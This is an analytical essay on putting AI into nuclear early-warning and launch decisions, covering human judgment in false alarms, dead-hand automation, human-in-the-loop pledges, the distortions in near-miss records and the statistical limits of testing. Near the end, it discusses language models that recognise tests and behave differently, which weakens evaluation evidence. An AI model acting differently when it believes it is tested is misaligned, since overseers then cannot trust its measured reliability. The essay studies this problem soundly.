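Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, argues in "Salvific User Error" (*Survival*, April–May 2026) that people have prevented nuclear disasters by failing to do as they were told. He thinks that doubt, fear and caution help keep deterrence stable, and that a machine without them would be more dangerous. RTVI, a Russian-language news outlet, quotes the article at length.

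One of Orlando's examples is from 5 October 1960, when a new radar in Greenland warned NORAD of a Soviet missile attack with a probability of 99.9 percent. Before NORAD informed the president, the radar station explained that the signals had bounced off the moon as it rose over Norway. The other example is Petrov, who according to Orlando did nothing, although his superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch if they had heard of the alarm.

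The examples are weaker than they look. In 1960, people checked a machine's output, but Orlando's account doesn't show that they broke a rule to do it. Petrov did call his superiors, and it is doubtful that they would have launched anything. Other departures from procedure increased the danger. If the witnesses from B-59 are right, Savitsky exceeded his orders when he called for the nuclear torpedo.

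The record of false alarms is also weak evidence of how well people judge them. With the peacetime figures used earlier for Petrov's shift, about 99.1 percent of alarms are false, so an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would almost always be right. So would a program that always returned "no attack", but both would miss a real attack.

Orlando is more convincing when he argues that people can use evidence that a system's designers never thought to include. Petrov knew that the satellite system had gone into service too early, which no sensor measured. Orlando also argues that AI copes badly with new situations, but he relies partly on CAPTCHA tests and GPT-4's inability to explain its reasoning, which are weak evidence about the models of 2026. He accepts AI for analysing data, gathering intelligence and making systems more reliable, but objects to letting it decide whether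 to launch.

### Better warning and its side effects

Advocates of AI in warning systems mostly want the uses that Orlando accepts. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) lists several. Software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or use an object's speed, shape and altitude to rule out false tracks. It could also look for unusual sensor readings that indicate a fault. Such a program might have caught the faulty computer chip of 1980, and one that tracked the sun's position might have flagged the alignment that caused Cosmos 1382's false alarm.

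In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former State Department official Chris McGuire calls it "profoundly wrong" to keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications altogether. He expects AI to be hugely beneficial for early warning and detection, and would reserve for the president only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The obstacles are partly technical. Horowitz and colleagues warned in 2019 that an enemy could fool a neural network with specially designed data, or corrupt the data it learns from. At the time, they judged such systems too immature to run nuclear operations without human control. Nuclear forces had long used older automation with handwritten rules, which is reliable in predictable settings but often fails in new ones. There is also no record of real nuclear attacks that a system could learn from.

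A warning system that produces fewer false alarms also gives officers better reasons to believe the false ones that remain. Suppose AI cuts the false-alarm rate from one shift in 1,000 to one in 10,000, and everything else stays as in the peacetime example. False alarms would then occur about once in 14 years instead of once in 16 months, and the probability that an alarm means a real attack would rise from 0.9 to 8.7 percent. More than nine alarms in ten would still be false, and the officer on duty might never have seen a false one. The improvement is large and still worth having, as long as officers know how often the alarms remain wrong.

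### Perimeter and automated threats

The Soviet Union went further and automated part of the process of launching a retaliatory strike. Schwartz and Horowitz describe its "dead hand" system, officially called Perimeter. Once someone had switched it on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and then could not reach the country's leaders, it treated them as dead and passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

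The officer could presumably have refused, so Perimeter was only semi-automatic. But an officer cut off from the leadership would have had little evidence beyond the system's own conclusions. Perimeter did give Soviet leaders a reason to be patient, because a leader who expects retaliation even after his own death has less need to fire on an unconfirmed alarm. The system also required an actual explosion, so sunlight on clouds could not have triggered it.

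Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have called for an American dead hand, arguing that new weapons leave leaders too little time to respond. Like Perimeter, their system would be meant for retaliation. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) considers a more aggressive use, in which a country invades a neighbour and threatens an automatic nuclear strike on anyone who intervenes.

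Such a threat is normally hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite nuclear retaliation. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing his steering wheel out of the window, because the other driver then knows he can't swerve. Automating the launch would make the threat believable in much the same way.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on 800 British citizens in 2023, about 1,060 more in early 2024, and 117 members of parliament later that year. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. When the warning was vague, 35 percent of the 2023 group thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored it. When the warning was an explicit nuclear threat, 56 percent thought so.

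Automation made the threat even more convincing. In the first group, people who read that a computer would order the strike put the probability of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. With automation, 20 percent strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 10.9 percent without it.

Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence for automation "somewhat inconsistent" across the three experiments. The first group read that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. Later versions omitted that sentence because a real system might allow someone to override it. Everyone who read about automation also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. A real government would struggle to prove this to an enemy, and automation adds little to a threat the enemy thinks is a bluff.

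Automation would also be dangerous for the country that made the threat. If the sensors had a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of wrongly detecting a NATO strike, a system left on for a 60-day crisis would have about a 0.6 percent chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake. Members of the public thought automation made an accident more likely, but the members of parliament did not.

Orlando values officers' ability to hesitate, but that ability weakens a threat because the enemy may count on it. A government that wants its threats believed therefore has a reason to remove people from the decision. Orlando partly concedes this, since he thinks attackers are less likely to attack if they suspect that retaliation might be automatic, which would add a kind of "AI madman" to deterrence. Suspicion may be enough, so a government could gain some of the benefit by keeping its rivals unsure whether it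 has such a system, without ever building one.

The temptation to automate is probably strongest for governments that doubt their weapons would survive a first strike. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) argues that countries with more confidence in their ability to retaliate are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI. That confidence may be falling. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States, China and Russia are all upgrading their arsenals to close what they see as gaps in deterrence. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that regimes that fear a coup have another motive, because automation would let a few trusted people control the weapons.

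### What governments have promised

The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for any action "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France adopted versions of the commitment later that year. McGuire says that when he proposed such a statement in mid-2021, Defense Department officials found the idea odd because they could not see why anyone would give these decisions to AI.

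In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted by War on the Rocks, a defence policy website. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House, counts it as a success that the same sentence appeared in both countries' accounts of the meeting, but he "wouldn't call it an agreement".

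The Lima statement covers less than the American commitment in the 2022 review. The word "informing" in the review extends that commitment to the people who prepare the president's information, at least where their work is critical. The Lima statement mentions only the decision. A country could comply with it even if a model detected an attack, estimated the enemy's intentions and drafted a single recommended response, as long as a leader then approved it.

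Neither text specifies what the human must be able to do, or how much time, evidence or freedom to refuse they need. A leader with five minutes and a one-page summary is in the loop, but it is unclear whether that amounts to control. Both countries also keep their military use of AI secret, so there is no obvious way to check compliance.

Nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI by October 2024. It urges states to train the people who use or approve military AI systems to understand the systems' limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The West Point results give some support for such training. But training cannot help an officer who never sees the evidence that a model has discarded, so a commitment to show people that evidence would also be useful.

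### How far adoption has gone

Experts give different impressions of how quickly AI is entering nuclear forces. In a June 2026 interview with War on the Rocks, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp said that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department was still working on some of them, such as the cybersecurity of nuclear communications, but was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

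Three months later, Isabelle Williams wrote in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that this integration was already under way. She includes the use of AI in intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support, all of which could affect how leaders interpret a warning.

The two accounts are compatible, because Williams counts as part of the nuclear problem much of what Scharre and Depp list as the Pentagon's other priorities. If the choke point can move to an earlier step, her broader definition is more useful. A model that analyses intelligence for a conventional war may also help determine whether a president believes that a nuclear attack is coming, even if nobody approved it for nuclear use.

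Conventional forces have gone much further. Kahn and colleagues report that with the Maven Smart System, which helps to identify targets, 20 people in the American army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. In the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. But cutting staff also removes many of the people who might have noticed a mistake.

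Agahi cites the 28 February 2026 strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, as an example of what can happen when armed forces do not adequately verify the intelligence behind AI-generated assessments. The strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. A model can process a target list flawlessly and still produce a wrong target if the list rests on faulty intelligence, and a commander who checks only the model's work will not find the error.

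Warning systems are moving in the same direction. In 2024, Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. By September 2026, according to Agahi, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had announced plans for technology that would combine data from satellites, radars and other sources and find connections that human analysts might miss. Depending on what it shows the officer, such a system could supply the independent evidence that Petrov lacked, or it could hide a disagreement between two sensors by showing a single high-confidence track.

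The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct fail-safe reviews, which are independent, periodic examinations of how its weapons could be used by accident, by mistake or without authorization. Williams argues that these reviews can no longer assume that systems behave as designed or that human judgment remains central. Reviewers could test the second assumption by feeding a false alarm into a warning system during an exercise and checking whether anyone between the sensor and the leader had the time and evidence to reject it.

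## What can be learned about a judgment that is rarely needed

An exercise with one false alarm shows how a few people behaved on one day. Reviewers would need many such alarms to estimate how often those people would judge wrongly, and that many are hard to find in the historical record or to produce in testing.

### Which near-misses become known

Lists of nuclear near-misses leave out any case that ended in nuclear war. If Petrov had confirmed the alarm and a war had followed, historians would describe that night as the start of the war.

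Suppose that half of all officers would dismiss an alarm like Petrov's and half would confirm it. If a confirmation led to war half the time, officers who dismissed the alarm would account for two-thirds of the peaceful outcomes. If it led to war one time in 100, they would account for barely more than half. This distortion is therefore large only if confirming an alarm was very dangerous, and Podvig doubts that it was.

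Secrecy probably distorts the record more. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the research institute Chatham House, lists 13 incidents of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002, none involving China, France or North Korea. The researchers warn that the known cases may be a small share of the total, and that Britain and the United States look worse than others partly because they publish more. The list ends twelve years before the report was published. The world may have become safer, but later incidents may also still be secret, since the stories of Petrov and B-59 took many years to come out.

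Even small lapses go unreported. In 2013, the US Air Force punished two missile officers over blast doors left open while a crew member slept. According to Lewis and colleagues, one of them admitted he had done it before without getting caught, and other officers told the Associated Press that it happened more often than the two documented cases suggested.

How researchers define a near-miss also matters. In *Historical Case Study*, Bennett identifies 13 close calls with accidental or unauthorised nuclear use. He counts a false alert only if it reached senior leaders or led to a higher state of readiness. This suits a study of serious dangers, but it leaves out cases such as a technician noticing a faulty sensor and switching to another. Bennett expects a fuller list to give a lower bound on the risk, since some close calls remain secret. But he also prefers to include doubtful cases at this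 stage, and the lower bound holds only if the listed cases were really close.

For these reasons, we cannot tell from the record what share of officers would have acted as Petrov did. If 20 officers faced convincing false alarms, for example, ten might dismiss them and ten might pass them on to superiors who caught the mistake. If half of the first group's stories became public but only a tenth of the second group's did, we would know of five officers who dismissed an alarm and one who passed it on, so the share who dismissed alarms would appear to be 83 percent instead of 50.

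We know how only one officer responded to Petrov's alarm: Petrov himself. Even if just one officer in 20 would have dismissed it, there was a 5 percent chance that such an officer was on duty. Petrov also knew the system unusually well, and nobody tested his colleagues.

### Was the system resilient or lucky?

People tend to find near-misses reassuring. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near-miss or a failure. Both groups rated the manager about as highly after a near-miss as after a success. In a second experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave all participants data on failures but told only some of them about earlier near-misses. The participants who were told about the near-misses made riskier choices.

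The effect depends on how people interpret the event. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people underestimate later dangers when they see a near-miss as a disaster that did not occur, but are more likely to take precautions when they see it as a disaster that almost happened. The paper defines a near-miss as a good outcome that depended on chance, which excludes last-minute heroic rescues. The popular stories about Petrov and Arkhipov would therefore not qualify, but a captain being delayed because a signalman happened to get stuck in a hatch would.

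Feeling safer after an incident can be reasonable. The incident is some evidence that a safeguard works if that safeguard stopped the error, but it is evidence of danger if the outcome depended on luck. Experts on nuclear history disagree about which description fits.

Lewis and colleagues conclude that nuclear use was more likely than people had assumed, and that individuals, often disobeying protocol, prevented it several times. But Tertrais (2017), who examined 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents in *“On the brink”—really?*, argues that the people in charge of nuclear weapons were, with rare exceptions, careful, and that the incidents were not very close to disaster. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, adds that countless crises, and even wars involving nuclear-armed states, have passed without nuclear use since 1945.

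The same fact can support opposite conclusions. After the training-tape alarm of 1979, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to President Carter that nobody had told Carter or his defence secretary about it. Brezhnev concluded that the world could be on the brink of war without the president knowing. An American officer could reply that the president did not need to know, because his subordinates had already found the mistake.

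Both sides give people much of the credit, but they disagree about whether careful people were a dependable part of the system or the right person happened to be there. Neither interpretation applies directly to a system in which a model makes the judgment. Relying on the view that people were dependable is also risky, since *The unbearable lightness of luck* argues that overconfidence in the control of nuclear weapons is itself a danger.

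Logs of ordinary false alarms would help settle the question. Suppose 1,000 false alarms each face up to three checks. In one system, each check fails one time in ten, whether or not the earlier checks failed. In the other, the later checks fail half the time if the first has failed, because they share a common cause.

| Where the false alarm ends | Independent checks | Checks with a common cause |
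|---|---|---|
| First check stops it | 900 | 900 |
| Second check stops it | 90 | 50 |
| Third check stops it | 9 | 25 |
| No check stops it | 1 | 25 |

In the resilient system, alarms become ten times rarer at each step. In the vulnerable one, half of the alarms that pass the first check also pass the second. But famous near-misses come mostly from the third row. A historian who knew of nine last-minute rescues could not tell whether they came from 1,000 alarms in the resilient system or 360 in the vulnerable one.

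Without such logs, historians can look at how many working checks remained when someone caught the error. In Petrov's case, data from the ground radars had not yet arrived, which supports the view that the system was resilient. Documents showing that his superiors already doubted the alarm would also support it. B-59 gives more support to the view that the system was vulnerable, because fewer people could have stopped the captain and chance delayed him. The same fault returning after engineers claimed to have fixed it would also suggest that a system was vulnerable.

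### How many tests are enough?

An engineer who tests an AI system can at least record every result, including the dull ones. Let *p* be the chance that the system fails a single test. If the tests are independent, the chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that would still leave a 5 percent chance of a perfect run is the solution to

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

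*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

By the rule of three, an engineer who runs 300 tests without a failure can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, or about 47,000 if the system fails one of them.

Here, "95 percent confident" means only that a system with a failure rate of at least 1 in 10,000 would pass all 30,000 tests no more than 5 percent of the time. The probability that a particular system is good enough also depends on what share of such systems are good enough, just as the probability that an alarm is correct depends on the base rate.

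The rule also shows that Gavin's long record proves little. If each of the 81 years since 1945 counts as an independent test, the absence of nuclear war is compatible with a risk of up to about 3.6 percent a year. The system being tested also changed during those years. Podvig describes how silo-based missiles changed Soviet deployment procedures in the second half of the 1960s.

Some safety targets are too strict to verify by testing. According to Lewis and colleagues, a 1957 American military study proposed that a hydrogen bomb should have less than a 1 in 10 million chance of exploding accidentally during its assumed ten-year life. To show by observation alone that the bombs met this target, the armed forces would have had to watch 30 million of them for ten years each.

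Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, study the same problem for programs that run continuously. They consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and then sees it run for *t*₀ hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another *t* hours is then

P(no failure for another *t* hours) = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

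If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, an observer with no other evidence can give it an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Aviation rules required fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for critical systems. To give a program even odds of running that long without failure, the observer would first have to see it run perfectly for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. The requirement is so strict because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 percent chance of one such failure.

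Finding and fixing faults becomes slower as a program improves, because testers find the common faults first. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, the average time between failures grew by a factor of about 3.7 between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time grew by a factor of almost 12. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

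Better statistics cannot remove this limit, because it comes from a lack of evidence. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing but states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

### Why the tests may not resemble real use

The rule of three works only if the tests are independent and representative, with the same mix of cases as real use. A warning classifier that examined one batch of satellite data per second could finish 30,000 batches in just over eight hours. But neighbouring batches would show much the same clouds and sunlight, so a perfect score would mainly show that the classifier could handle that day's weather. The false alarm of 1983 required an unusual alignment around the equinox, which a single day's test could easily miss.

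Suppose such strange conditions occur on one shift in 1,000 and the classifier gives a false alarm on half of those shifts. Its true failure rate is then at least 1 in 2,000. If the 30,000 tests all come from ordinary shifts, the classifier may pass every one, and the engineers will conclude that its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000.

Missed attacks are harder to test for than false alarms because nobody has ever carried out a nuclear missile attack. Test launches can show whether a sensor detects a rocket, but not how an enemy would hide or disguise an attack. Engineers have to invent the attacks they test against, and an enemy may choose one they did not think of.

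A language model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Touchent used a fictional contest because several models refused a direct question about launching. This gives some reason to worry, since if the apparent setting can determine whether a model answers, it may also affect the answer.

If a model recognised 90 percent of 30,000 tests as tests, only the other 3,000 would show how it responds when it takes an alarm to be real. A perfect score on those 3,000 would support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, rather than the 1 in 10,000 that all 30,000 could have supported if none had been recognised. The engineers might not know which 3,000 they were, and tests realistic enough to pass as real might differ from the rest in other ways.

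Engineers also have to gather much of the evidence for a system's reliability again with each new version. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do, so engineers regain confidence only after the repaired program has run for a long time without failing. Retraining a language model to fix a fault can change its answers to unrelated questions. Engineers can run the old tests on the new version within hours, but if they used those tests to correct it, a perfect score is no longer independent evidence of its reliability.

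A developer's good record is only weak evidence that its next product will meet a standard. Littlewood and Strigini show that if we start with no opinion about the developer, and all *n* of its products so far have met the standard, the chance that the next one will is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). After ten successful models, the eleventh would still have a one in twelve chance of falling short. This calculation assumes that the eleventh resembles the others, which they consider optimistic for software.

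### Simulation, shadow operation and proof

Engineers can respond that they have other sources of evidence. The most plentiful is simulation. They can calculate where the sun and satellites will be at any time, add clouds, and generate millions of false alarms, including rare ones like that of 1983. They can also simulate attacks. But the results depend on whether the simulator includes everything that matters. A cautious approach, which Littlewood and Strigini describe for engineering assumptions in general, is to assume that the system fails whenever the assumptions are false:

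P(failure) ≤ P(failure | simulator is right) + P(simulator is wrong)

If simulations show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, but 1 percent of real cases involve something the simulator leaves out, the real failure rate could be as high as 1.01 percent. A million more simulated cases would hardly lower that bound, so engineers would have to learn more about the real world to improve it.

In shadow operation, the model receives live data alongside human officers, but nobody acts on its answers. The ordinary cases are therefore representative, and if the model gets exactly the same input as it would in real use, most of the problem of it recognising a test disappears. However, the method is slow. With two 12-hour shifts a day, it would take about four years without a false alarm to show that they occur on fewer than one shift in 1,000. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take 41 years, and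 the developer would have replaced the model many times by then. Several warning centres could run the trial at once, but their results would not be independent if they watched the same sky.

Shadow operation also provides no real attacks, and it cannot show how officers will behave once they rely on the model. Littlewood and Strigini similarly point out that an alarm system's effect on safety depends on how it presents information and how well its operators are trained, as well as on its false alarms and misses.

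Formal proof can cover every possible input without any data on attacks. Engineers could prove that a small program never outputs "attack" unless two sensors agree. This would rule out one kind of mistake completely, provided that the proof is correct and the program matches its mathematical description. It would not show that the sensors are right, or that sunlight could never fool both of them. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems existed yet. Their view is more than thirty years old, but "Is this an attack?" is still not a small, well-understood problem, so proof is more useful for checking the parts around a model than for checking its judgment.

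Combining these methods is better than relying on one. A proof can exclude some errors, simulation can expose the model to rare conditions, and shadow operation can reveal what the simulator left out. Littlewood and Strigini expect such combinations to raise confidence only modestly, and they prefer to design the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be extremely reliable. British guidelines for nuclear power stations did not allow engineers to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was needed. Any further protection had to come from separate safeguards. An early-warning system could also be designed so that it doesn't depend on extremely reliable software.

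### Human officers have a short record too

Nobody has tested a human officer on a real nuclear attack either. An officer who did one realistic drill a week for 20 years would complete about 1,040. Even if the officer judged every one correctly, the rule of three would show only that the error rate was below about 1 in 350. Officers can recognise drills too. A replacement officer also differs in temperament and experience, much as a new version of a model differs from the old one.

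Their test results can also mislead. Lewis and colleagues cite a 2014 newspaper report that the American air force had suspended 34 people at nuclear sites over cheating on tests. A year earlier, 17 officers at Minot Air Force Base lost their authority to launch missiles after the base received a "D" for its safety record. Such inspections can reveal careless crews, but they give little evidence of whether an officer would recognise a convincing false alarm.

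It is easier to collect evidence about a model than about an officer, because identical copies of it can take thousands of tests at once and the results apply to all of them. But every copy also shares any fault that the tests miss.

A model does not have to be perfect to be an improvement. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of surgery, where humans are known to make many mistakes, so a moderately reliable robot could make patients safer. The error rate of missile-warning officers is unknown, so a government could not use the historical record to show whether a model was better or worse than the officers it replaced. Giving officers and models the same simulated alarms and attacks would allow a fairer comparison, but only for situations the engineers had thought of.
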